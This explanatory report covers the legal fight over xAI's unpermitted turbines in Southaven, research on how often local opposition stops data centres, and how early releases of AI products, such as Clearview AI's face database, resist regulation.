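Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the land in July 2025. On 25 July Mayo emailed Mississippi's environmental regulator about the company's plans and said that, in its view, it could install and run the turbines without permits.

The regulator agreed four days later, on the grounds that each turbine would stay attached to a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile", and would leave within twelve months. The first three turbines were on site on 1 August.

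The state's plan exempts mobile sources. The NAACP argues that this means vehicles and other machines that pollute as they move, and cites a federal regulation that counts a turbine as stationary even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". At Southaven, workers laid concrete pads under the turbines and installed transformers, gas lines and water pipes. The NAACP also says that Mississippi has no exemption for plants that stay less than a year. Its lawyers also accused the regulator of misusing an exemption for portable "nonroad engines", which they say covers much smaller generators, News From The States reported.

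The plant grew throughout the dispute. The table uses the NAACP's figures up to January 2026. Later counts come from Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026), Gizmodo, Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) and Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | What was happening |
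|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | The regulator had called them exempt three days earlier |
| October 2025 | 18 | At least nine were running on the last day of the month |
| January 2026 | 27 | The NAACP was about to send notice that it would sue |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | The NAACP sued |
| May 2026 | 46 | The NAACP asked for an order to stop the turbines |
| June 2026 | 57 | The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case |
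| October 2026 | 69 | The court refused to dismiss it |

xAI says it has already removed nearly a dozen turbines, so some of the 69 may have gone by October. Still, the number of turbines more than doubled in the six months after the NAACP sued.

Mississippi held a public hearing, but for a different plant. After the first turbines arrived, MZX Tech applied for a permit to build 41 permanent turbines on the same site, with a total capacity of 1,200 megawatts. By the hearing on 17 February 2026, unpermitted turbines had been there for more than six months. The state issued the permit in March. The NAACP quotes an email between federal and state officials about the "rush to get this permit finalized". The NAACP and other groups have appealed against that permit too.

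The owner of a trailer-mounted turbine can easily remove it and use it elsewhere or sell it, so almost all of its cost is recoverable in the formula's terms. The turbines alone would therefore give the project little protection, and the protection comes from the data centre that depends on them.

### Reconciling the emissions figures

Reports of the case give figures for annual nitrogen oxide emissions ranging from 87 tons to more than 5,000. The figures cover different groups of turbines, and some are legal limits while others are estimates of what the equipment could release.

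| Turbines | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Tons per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 permitted turbines, Memphis | 247 MW | 87 (legal limit) | 0.35 |
| 41 permitted turbines, Southaven | 1,200 MW | 423 (legal limit) | 0.35 |
| First 27 unpermitted turbines, Southaven | 495 MW | About 1,700 (the NAACP's estimate) | 3.4 |

The unpermitted turbines could emit about ten times as much per megawatt as the permitted ones, most likely because of differences in equipment. Only 14 of the 27 had selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The NAACP says the best controls would cut emissions from the others by 90 per cent or more. A permit would have settled which controls to use before the turbines arrived.

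Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The formaldehyde estimate for the first 27 turbines was 19 tons. That estimate grew by a factor of about 2.5, and the number of turbines grew by a factor of about 2.6 between January and October, so the higher figures probably describe the larger plant. Nitrogen oxides grew by a factor of about 2.9, which would make sense if fewer of the new turbines had catalysts.

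Actual emissions are almost certainly lower than the estimates, because the turbines don't all run at full capacity all year. A thermal camera flown over the plant on 31 October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. The estimates are useful mainly because the law uses potential emissions to decide who needs a permit. The NAACP's estimate of 1,700 tons is almost seven times the threshold, so the plant would need a permit even if that estimate were far too high.

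xAI and the NAACP also disagree about local air quality. xAI says that the government has formally designated the area as meeting the standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that its modelling shows the turbines won't cause violations. The NAACP says that monitors in the county have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. The area can have both the designation and the high readings, because a designation can remain in place long after the readings have changed.

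### The government tries to end the case

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, but for most violations they have to warn the polluter, the state and the EPA 60 days in advance. If the state or the EPA sues the polluter and pursues the case diligently, the citizens can't bring their own. The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026. Neither the state nor the EPA sued, and the NAACP filed its case exactly 60 days later. On 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction against the unpermitted turbines.

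By then the EPA seemed to have settled the legal question against xAI. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the agency had ruled in January that turbines like these need permits before they can run. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so this is one side's account of the EPA's position.

On 15 June the federal government asked to join the case as a plaintiff, alongside the NAACP, so that it could ask the judge to dismiss the case permanently. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law. The Act lets the government intervene in any citizen suit, and the department said that this must include the right to end one. In July the department said that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin,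 also backed the request, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

The government also said that the armed forces depend on Grok, the chatbot that runs on the Southaven power. According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), the government quoted a declaration that Grok had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. It added that Mississippi thought a shutdown would badly disrupt the state's economy.

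xAI made a similar argument to a federal appeals court on 12 October. If the judge stopped the turbines, it wrote, "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function". It predicted billions of dollars in losses and said that hundreds of millions of people who use Grok and other companies' models would notice.

These are the arguments one would expect after an early commitment. Few people could have made them in July 2025, when the site had no turbines and Colossus 2 had not opened. Some of the claimed harm may be real, and a judge deciding whether to stop the turbines has to consider the public interest, but the harm has no bearing on whether xAI needed a permit. xAI's two main points are also in tension. It says that the turbines are "truly temporary", with a retirement date for each one in an enforceable state order, and that it can't do without them. Both could be true for a while, but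 the regulator has already let some turbines stay five months beyond the original twelve because the permanent ones are late.

On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but held that the government couldn't dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. The government had already appealed in September, claiming that her delay amounted to a refusal. She called that appeal premature, and the appeals court refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 23 October the government filed a new claim asking her to declare that the suit couldn't continue over its objection.

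In *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects the question to reach the appeals court quickly and perhaps the Supreme Court. It notes that the government's reasoning could extend to other environmental laws. If the government won, a builder with allies in the administration could run unpermitted equipment with little to fear from neighbours' lawsuits.

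### The ruling of 30 October

xAI had its own motion to dismiss. It argued that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources, that the NAACP had no right to sue on behalf of its members, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional.

Judge Brown rejected all three arguments on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her ruling that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan. On the constitutional argument, she wrote that the plaintiffs "sue on their own behalf, in their own name", so they aren't using the government's powers.

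The judge also found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position in the regulator's letter, but that the court didn't have to follow that position (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). This matters to builders elsewhere because developers often ask a regulator whether they need a permit, and a written "no" has usually been enough to reassure lenders. *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, had predicted that a ruling for the NAACP would confirm that a state's approval doesn't necessarily prevent a private suit.

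The ruling rejected xAI's main defence, which makes a finding against the company more likely, but the NAACP still has to prove that xAI broke the law. If it does, the judge will have to decide what xAI should pay and whether the turbines must stop. Under Mississippi's rules, the later permit for the 41 permanent turbines doesn't excuse any earlier violations.

xAI does have a fairness argument. It asked the responsible agency before it installed anything, and it got the answer in writing. A homebuilder in that position would deserve sympathy. But xAI had been through the same dispute in Memphis and had just received a permit there. It knew that the exemption was contested, and it chose to rely on it rather than apply first and wait.

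### What the penalty could cost

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or $45.4 million for a year. If the judge counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be about $1.23 billion. Any money goes to the US Treasury.

The number of violations per day depends on the rule. The requirement for a preconstruction permit covers the plant as a whole, which suggests one violation a day. The limits on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde apply to individual turbines, so the argument for counting each turbine separately is stronger. The NAACP makes three claims, and if each counted as one violation a day, the maximum penalty would be about $136 million a year.

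Epoch AI estimated the buildings and equipment at Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion after sixteen months. A year of penalties for one violation would be about 0.13 per cent of that, and penalties of $1.23 billion would be 3.4 per cent.

The penalties are better compared with the cost of waiting. At the earlier estimate of $3.8 billion a year for an idle gigawatt, leaving 12 megawatts of computers idle costs about as much as the maximum daily penalty for one violation. Even the smallest turbines at Southaven produce more than that, at 13 megawatts each. If the judge fined xAI the maximum for all 27 turbines, the penalty would be $3.4 million a day. Running the turbines would have avoided about $5.2 million a day in idle costs if all 495 megawatts went to computers that would otherwise have stood idle, or about $3.9 million if a quarter of the power went to cooling and other overheads.

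On these assumptions, a company that expected the largest possible fine would still be better off financially if it didn't wait for the permit. The calculation leaves out fuel, legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, and it assumes that xAI had no other source of power. But it also leaves out revenue from the computers, which would increase the gain from not waiting.

Judges rarely impose the maximum. The Act requires them to consider good faith, past compliance, the seriousness of the violation and how much the polluter gained by breaking the law. The regulator's letter should reduce the penalty, while the history in Memphis and the money saved should increase it. xAI seems more worried about an injunction, which it predicts would cause billions in losses. But a halt matters less to both sides as the permanent turbines replace the temporary ones. If the case lasts long enough,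 the NAACP may win an order only after xAI has removed the turbines it covers.

### A stop-work order in Georgia

Regulators can also act before the equipment runs. In Newton County, east of Atlanta, VoltaGrid and Serverfarm applied in 2025 to build a power plant for a data centre that was already under construction. They wanted 33 gas engines and 37 emergency diesel generators. While the state was still reviewing the application, somebody reported that work on the power plant had begun.

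Georgia's Environmental Protection Division sent both companies violation notices around the start of July 2026. It ordered them to stop work immediately and explain why they had started, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta data center didn’t have permits to start construction* (2026). Maurice Carter, leader of the local environmental group Sustainable Newton, said it felt as though the plant had sprung up "overnight".

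The companies in Georgia and Mississippi both hurried because they needed power sooner than the usual process would allow. Georgia's regulators treated the early work as a violation, while Mississippi's had approved it in advance. Georgia also acted before the engines had any computers to power, so the companies couldn't claim that an order would cut off users or the armed forces. The stoppage left their crews idle and delayed their work.

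Even so, the state relied on a tip to discover the construction, much as the residents of Memphis and Southaven had to notice the turbines for themselves. The order also leaves in place what the companies had already built. If the state goes on to approve the same engines in the same place, the companies will have lost a few weeks and perhaps paid a fine for starting early. The order protects the neighbours' chance to object only if officials are still willing to refuse the permit or have the engines moved now that the foundations are in the ground.

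## How often local opposition stops a data centre

Projects such as those in Trenton, Tucson and Southaven are well documented because people fought over them, so they can't show how often opponents win. Miklian, a professor at the University of Oslo, has come closest to an overall count. He combined four public sources into an inventory of 2,191 American data centre projects and established the county and month of the announcement for 898 of them. By October 2026, builders had started 388 of these (43 per cent), developers had cancelled 95 (11 per cent), and 415 were still only planned.

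In these records, opposition has stopped at most about one in ten announced projects. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 95 cancelled projects probably failed for lack of money or a grid connection. It could also rise, because nearly half of the projects are undecided and developers cancelled about a fifth of the 483 that have an outcome.

### When local governments act

Miklian matched the projects to 603 moratoria and other restrictions that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. They adopted 534 of these in 2026.

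He then asked when counties adopt their first restriction, using the 274 counties that had an announced project and usable dates. Of these, 33 adopted one in the month of the announcement or the five months after it, nine more in the following six months, and twelve in the year after that. In an average month, about one county in a thousand adopts its first restriction. Comparing counties within the same calendar month, Miklian estimates that the monthly rate is 1.76 percentage points higher during the first six months after an announcement. The increase is 0.38 points in months six to eleven, which could be chance, and 0.49 points after that.

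An announcement therefore makes a restriction much more likely, and most of the effect comes early. But only 33 of the 274 counties (12 per cent) adopted a restriction within six months of an announcement, and another nine already had one. About 85 per cent had no restriction by then, although some of the announcements are too recent for six months to have passed.

Of the 445 counties that adopted a restriction, most (256) had no data centre project on record. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes the same trend of governments writing rules before any developer applies. A rule adopted that early can't conflict with a vested right, because nobody has yet filed or built anything.

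Restrictions may also spread from place to place. Iowa's Linn County paused new data centre applications in July 2026, and seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in another county, did the same. Waterloo residents had pressed for the pause after learning that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. Miklian found that counties adopted restrictions at higher rates when they shared an opposition group with a recent adopter, but his estimates are based on 16 adoptions and their intervals include zero.

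### Do early restrictions stop construction?

Miklian counted a project as facing an early restriction if any government in its county adopted one within six months of the project's announcement. The table gives his results for the 898 projects. The last column compares each group's rate of construction starts with the rate for projects that faced no early restriction, adjusted for announcement month and project size.

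| Projects | Number | Started | Cancelled | Adjusted gap in starts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | 71 (9%) | – |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | 24 (22%) | −7.89 |
| of which, opposition recorded beforehand | 71 | 17 (24%) | 14 (20%) | −1.35 |
| of which, no opposition recorded beforehand | 39 | 1 (3%) | 10 (26%) | −20.16 |

Most of the raw gap in starts, 16 per cent against 47, disappears after the adjustment. Of the 110 projects, 86 were announced in 2026 and so had at most ten months to break ground. Few projects announced that recently have started anywhere. The adjusted gap is 7.89 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more, so the data are compatible with no effect.

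Miklian's claim in his introduction that restrictions adopted in the first six months are "most likely to be effective in halting eventual construction" is stronger than his estimates support. The interval is one problem. Another is that his main comparison is between projects that faced an early restriction and all the others, including those that never faced one, so it doesn't compare early restrictions with late ones. When he tried windows of three, nine and twelve months, every interval included zero.

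Ten of the 24 cancelled projects were cancelled before the restriction came in, so the restriction can't have caused those cancellations. Eight were cancelled after it, and six in the same month. Nine of the cancellation dates are the dates of news reports, so some of those developers may have given up earlier.

A restriction somewhere in the county also may not apply to the project. A city's moratorium has no force outside the city limits, and some moratoriums exempt projects already under way. Independence, Missouri, exempted a Nebius data centre by name, yet Miklian's method counts that project as facing a restriction. Excluding it widens the gap to 8.76 points, though the interval still just includes zero. Miklian states nearly all of these limits near the end of the paper, and they deserve more weight than the wording of his introduction.

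### Why organised opposition made so little difference

Miklian found that projects were more likely to have started building where his sources recorded opposition before the restriction (17 of 71) than where they recorded none (one of 39). He had expected the opposite, that early restrictions would have the most effect where residents had organised before the vote. The adjusted difference is 18.81 percentage points, with an interval from 6.67 to 31.12, and is the clearest result in the construction analysis.

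His explanation is that a permit application gives residents something to organise against but can also exempt the project from a moratorium that covers only new applications, as happened with Nebius in Birmingham, Alabama. On this account, opposition appears where a project is already well advanced and doesn't itself help construction. By then, a moratorium mostly protects residents from later projects.

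This fits the cases on vested rights, but poor records could produce the same pattern. Counties with no recorded opposition also tend to have fewer local news outlets, so construction starts there might go unrecorded. Only one start was recorded among the 39 projects, so three or four missed ones would shrink the gap considerably. The opposition records are also unreliable. Miklian had language models check 100 entries from one of the trackers he used. In that check, the source excerpts fully supported the naming of the group in seven entries and partly supported it in ten.

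### Local news and notice

Residents can act within six months of an announcement only if they hear about the project. For 191 counties whose first project appeared between January 2025 and August 2026, Miklian searched for local or regional reporting that identified the project. Journalists had covered the project by the month of its announcement in about half of the counties. The share was 60 per cent in counties with at least three news outlets and 40 per cent in the rest.

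In 15 counties, the coverage gave the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or public meeting, and the median notice was 12 days. Juab County, Utah, gave about the same notice online before its four-minute hearing. Residents attended, asked questions or spoke in 11 of the 15 counties, but 12 days is very little time to read an air permit application or hire a lawyer.

Residents also acted earlier in counties with news coverage. By the announcement month, they had taken recorded action in 22 of the 95 counties with coverage, compared with 9 of the 96 without. But restrictions were about as common in both groups. In the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted one, as did 10 of 82 without. Miklian's abstract suggests that access to local media triggers more successful resistance. His figures show that news helps residents act, but not whether their action changes the result.

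### Projects, dollars and gigawatts

Other organisations have tried to measure the effect of opposition, and their headlines seem to contradict each other. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, tracks local campaigns across the United States and counts projects that opposition has "blocked or delayed". It counted 20 in the second quarter of 2025, worth some $96 billion, according to Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 in the first quarter of 2026, worth about $130 billion. For the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 projects worth $68 billion.

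Relae, which also tracks these disputes, counts only projects that have been stopped outright. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), it found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and valued them at $64 billion. Of the 16, local governments formally denied seven and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, counted at least 25 cancellations in 2025 and nearly 100 projects that faced some opposition. If all the cancelled projects were contested, about a quarter of contested projects failed that year.

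SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data centre forecasts to technology companies and investors, sees much less disruption. In October 2026 it checked the moratoria project by project and found that, of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with a moratorium, roughly 2.3 gigawatts, or 11 per cent, were likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The other moratoria usually did not cover the project's site, affect a permit it needed or overlap with its timeline. The figure excludes a pause by Texas's environmental regulator, which is a state measure rather than a local ban.

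| Source | What it counts | Most recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Miklian | Construction starts where a county acted early | 18 of 110 projects, by October 2026 |
| Data Center Watch | Projects that opposition blocked or delayed | 45, worth $68 billion, in April to June 2026 |
| Relae | Projects stopped outright | 16, worth $64 billion, in July to September 2026 |
| Heatmap | Cancelled and contested projects | At least 25 and nearly 100, in 2025 |
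| SemiAnalysis | Capacity that moratoria will probably delay | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, October 2026 |

Much of the disagreement is about which projects to count. SemiAnalysis treats a project as likely to happen once the developer has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that opposition commonly kills rezonings that existed only on paper and rarely slows a project with money behind it. Their forecast for capacity opening in 2026 had moved by about 1 per cent in six months for the largest technology companies' own sites, and by less than 5 per cent for sites that others build for them. Data Center Watch can count a paper project at its full announced price, so a failed rezoning might add billions of dollars to its total without affecting SemiAnalysis's count.

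The SemiAnalysis audit also covers only moratoria, so it misses projects that a council votes down. Most projects that fail do so for reasons other than a moratorium. In Relae's count, zoning bans account for four of 16 cancellations.

Data Center Watch's totals for projects affected by local opposition in the first half of 2026 add up to $198 billion, or about 5 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. The figure could be as high as 16 gigawatts if the announced prices leave out servers and networking, as some do. It could also be lower, because a project delayed in both quarters may be counted twice. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, so opposition may have affected a substantial share of a year's construction, though the effects range from a hearing postponed by a month to a permanent refusal.

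When neighbours stop a data centre, its investors may still get the capacity elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that developers increasingly withdraw before a formal vote, so that other counties can't cite a refusal, and then try a friendlier place. Many developers also hold land in several places and abandon some of it without an announcement, so counts of cancellations miss some sites where opposition succeeded.

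A ban can deter developers from proposing projects at all, and no source includes a count of projects that were never proposed. SemiAnalysis regards most moratoria as irrelevant because they cover places where little was planned. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban in April, had less than 5 megawatts in the pipeline. In Miklian's view, a county that adopts such a restriction removes itself from developers' consideration in advance. The absence of recorded projects in 256 counties is consistent with both views.

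Each organisation's customers may also influence what it emphasises. Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk, and only the paid version lists the projects behind its totals. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts that look better if the industry builds on schedule. These incentives are no reason to disbelieve either organisation, but outsiders can't check the underlying lists.

### Two funded projects that opponents hurt

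SemiAnalysis acknowledges that money and advanced plans don't always protect a project. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning a Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which would make its own electricity from gas. They applied for two separate power plants, each with a requested nitrogen oxide limit just under the 250-ton federal threshold. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the state ordered a public hearing, citing roughly 7,155 comments and the applicant's plan to change its filings.

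Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells. Fuel cells need gas too, and the state had already refused the pipeline a route across state land in March. Oracle still told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029. They blame the permits, the pipeline and organised opposition that slowed every step. Because an air permit was required first, the people who sent the 7,155 comments had something to delay, unlike the neighbours in Southaven.

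QTS and Compass have abandoned their multibillion-dollar data centre complex beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, according to an article from the University of Florida. Prince William County had approved the complex and spent more than $1.7 million defending it against residents and the American Battlefield Trust. Knuhtsen and colleagues count the Compass withdrawal among projects that had only been announced. That fits Compass's equipment orders, but the companies had also obtained a rezoning and the county's support.

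### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November, dozens of American communities voted on questions about data centres, and almost all chose the restrictive side. Miklian counts 42 questions, all with restrictive results. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, counts 40 restrictive results out of 41. CNBC also counted 41 measures, in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

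| Result | Miklian | Bonatesta |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a restriction | 29 | 27 |
| Voters rejected a measure favouring data centres | 13 | 13 |
| Voters rejected a restriction | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 41 |
| States | 8 | 10 |

The one exception in Ballotpedia's list is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a measure to tighten the review of large developments. Miklian probably omits Harwood because he includes only questions specific to data centres. Without Harwood, Ballotpedia would have 40 measures, while Miklian has 42. His list also covers two fewer states, and Harwood explains only one of them, so he must have at least three questions that Ballotpedia leaves out or counts differently. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, counts 45, again with Harwood as the only exception. Its *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes only questions that are themselves about data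 centres, plus voter-approval rules written to stop one.

The dispute over one town matters little because the side favouring restrictions won by wide margins. Its support ranged from 60.1 to 88.3 per cent in Miklian's list, with a median of 77.2. Of the 38 places he could match to the 2024 presidential vote, 29 had voted Republican. In 29 of the 42 votes, the proposal was a restriction and voters passed it, so Miklian is wrong to write in his abstract that voters rejected all 42 data centre proposals.

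Most of these votes came too early or too late to stop a particular project. Ten of the 42 were advisory. Another 26 were binding restrictions, including bans, moratoria and new conditions, and a federal court in Trenton is now considering whether such restrictions can apply to a project already under way. The other six were binding votes on whether to approve a development permission or a deal with a developer. Four were rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, one would have opened an area of Boulder City, Nevada, to data centres, and one concerned the terms for negotiating with a developer in Ashville, Ohio. Voters rejected all six. Campaigners also tend to seek votes where they expect to win, so the results are a weaker guide to places where nobody has organised.

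Harwood, a town of about 940 people, is the most interesting case of early commitment. Applied Digital, which also won approval for its Louisiana campus under code names, broke ground in Harwood in September 2025. In *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, says that residents had learned of the project about three weeks earlier. The company replies that it holds far more community meetings for its projects than the law requires. Swartz's group drafted the measure after construction began, and it lost by 325 votes to 105.

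The measure's defeat does not necessarily mean that the town had accepted the data centre already being built there. The measure would not have affected that project, run by Applied Digital, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). It would have required independent reviews and public hearings for any large development, and the mayor opposed it as too expensive for a small city. Its backers blame the defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). In Trenton, where construction was also under way, about 80 per cent of voters chose the ban.

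### Whether starting early works

These sources are consistent with early commitment protecting a project. Most failures come before a developer has its permits, and projects rarely fail once they have funding and approvals. Of the 71 projects Miklian counted in counties where residents had organised first, 17 started construction, which also fits this pattern.

The pattern would look much the same if early commitment had no effect. Developers invest in the projects they think will succeed and drop weaker ones before spending much on them, so the surviving projects would have had more spent on them anyway. Large companies can also afford better lawyers and choose friendlier counties. To measure the effect of timing, a researcher would have to compare similar projects whose builders committed before and after the neighbours could object, but none of these sources records that. Miklian measures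 time from the public announcement, when a developer may already have held the land, the power agreement and the tax deal for a year. Of the 18 projects that started construction despite an early restriction, two are known to have started before it and one after it. The order is unknown for the other 15 because they have no recorded start month.

Counts of contested projects are also biased because they miss the cases where the strategy works best. If a builder is far enough along when people find out, they may decide that a fight is pointless, and no tracker of opposition will list the project. When a secret project leaks too soon, as in Tucson, it goes into the records as a win for opponents. In Juab County, a researcher counting disputes on the day of the vote would have found none.

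## AI products released before rules exist

Most AI products need no permit before release, so opponents have no application to contest, and they usually hear of a product when its first users do. Software should otherwise be easier to stop than a data centre, because an operator can switch off a chatbot in minutes and the clean-up cost in the finish-or-stop formula for half-built projects is close to zero. An early release becomes hard to reverse when other people depend on the product, or when the company has used or given away something it can't take back.

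Individual users are a product's weakest protection against regulators. They complain when a service disappears, but most can find another. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT went offline there for four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while use of tools that bypass internet blocks rose. Some users already relied on ChatGPT four months after its release, but they adapted within days, perhaps partly by evading the ban.

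Businesses that build on a product have more to lose. They send requests to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and they may have signed contracts on the assumption that the model will keep working. When OpenAI decided to close its video generator, Sora, it planned to close the public app on 26 April 2026 but keep the API open for these customers until 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

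Data is harder to withdraw once a company has trained a model on it. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. No particular weight contains a particular book, so an engineer can't find the book and delete it. To be sure of removing its influence, the company has to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the book and repeat the training without it. "Unlearning" methods, which adjust the finished model, take less computation, but researchers have often recovered the supposedly removed material afterward.

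Open-weight releases, which let anyone download a model, are the hardest to undo. People who have the files can run the model on their own hardware and share copies, and nobody has a list of those copies.

The table ranks the four from easiest to hardest to reverse.

| What holds the release in place | What undoing it takes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Switching off or blocking the service | The company or a regulator |
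| Businesses built on the product | Notice, and time to move to another supplier | The company or a regulator |
| Data absorbed in training | Deleting the model, or training it again without the data | The company, and outsiders can hardly check |
| Downloaded weights | Deleting every copy | Nobody |

### Making the law part of the business plan

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) gave a name to companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, such as Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the betting company DraftKings. Ordinary lobbying, by contrast, mostly defends profits a company already makes, according to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship. An earlier abstract of the paper described how such a company enters a market quickly, grows "too big to ban" before regulators can respond, and mobilises its users if regulators do act.

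Uber's history follows that sequence closely. In October 2010, a few months after the service opened in San Francisco as UberCab, city and state officials ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi business. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013 California created a new licence category that fitted Uber's existing service. Low fares helped it grow, and *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), an article in a University of Chicago law journal, cites a 2014 WIRED piece that described Uber's price cuts as a way to become too big to ban. When New York's mayor proposed a cap on its cars in 2015, Uber added a feature to its app showing customers the long waits it said the cap would cause, and the city dropped the proposal.

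Support from users didn't always protect Uber from regulation. In Austin, Texas, Uber and its rival Lyft spent more than $8 million on a 2016 ballot measure to avoid fingerprint checks for drivers, but voters rejected it. Both companies left the city and returned a year later, after the state legislature overrode Austin's rules. New York adopted a cap on ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, when drivers as well as taxi owners were complaining. Growing quickly gave Uber more time and a better bargaining position, but it didn't permanently prevent regulation.

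*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* views the practice more favourably than most critics do, arguing that it offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. Austin's voters could judge a service they had used instead of a proposal on paper. The state then overrode their judgement, so lobbying had more influence than their feedback.

AI companies enter markets much as Uber did, but their disputes are usually different. When the products below came out, few places had rules written for AI, and the EU's AI Act later gave existing products extra time to comply. Objectors therefore used older privacy and copyright laws. Pollman and Barry thought companies did best when they fought state and local laws through politics rather than in court. Copyright in the United States is federal law that judges interpret, so having many satisfied users helps a defendant less. The people harmed may also not use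 the product.

### Clearview AI's face database

Clearview AI collected photographs of faces from public websites and built a search engine from them. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and Clearview returns other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. Few people outside police forces knew of it until The New York Times reported on it in January 2020. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, the class action against Clearview alleged that the company had by then copied more than three billion photographs without consent.

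The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under an Illinois law on biometric data, and they settled in May 2022. Clearview can no longer offer its database to most private companies nationwide, and it can't sell to anyone in Illinois for five years, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), an entry in a database of AI lawsuits. ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* adds that Clearview agreed to stop giving individual police officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. Clearview kept the database and the right to sell to governments outside Illinois.

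Foreign regulators fined Clearview and ordered it to delete their residents' data, with little effect. Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview challenged the fine, and ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the commissioner won on jurisdiction in October 2025 but Clearview got permission to appeal that December. Italy fined Clearview €20 million. In April 2025, an Italian commissioner said the company hadn't paid and still held Italians' data, according to Biometric Update.

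A nationwide class action in the United States led to an unusual settlement, which gave the class the value of a 23 per cent stake in Clearview. Fortune (2024) quoted the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Jon Loevy, as saying that the company had nowhere near enough cash to pay fair compensation. The stake would mostly pay out if someone bought Clearview or it went public, so people whose facial images it had collected would gain from its commercial success. Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* put the stake at about $51.75 million. A bipartisan group of states objected that nothing in the deal would stop the company from using the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

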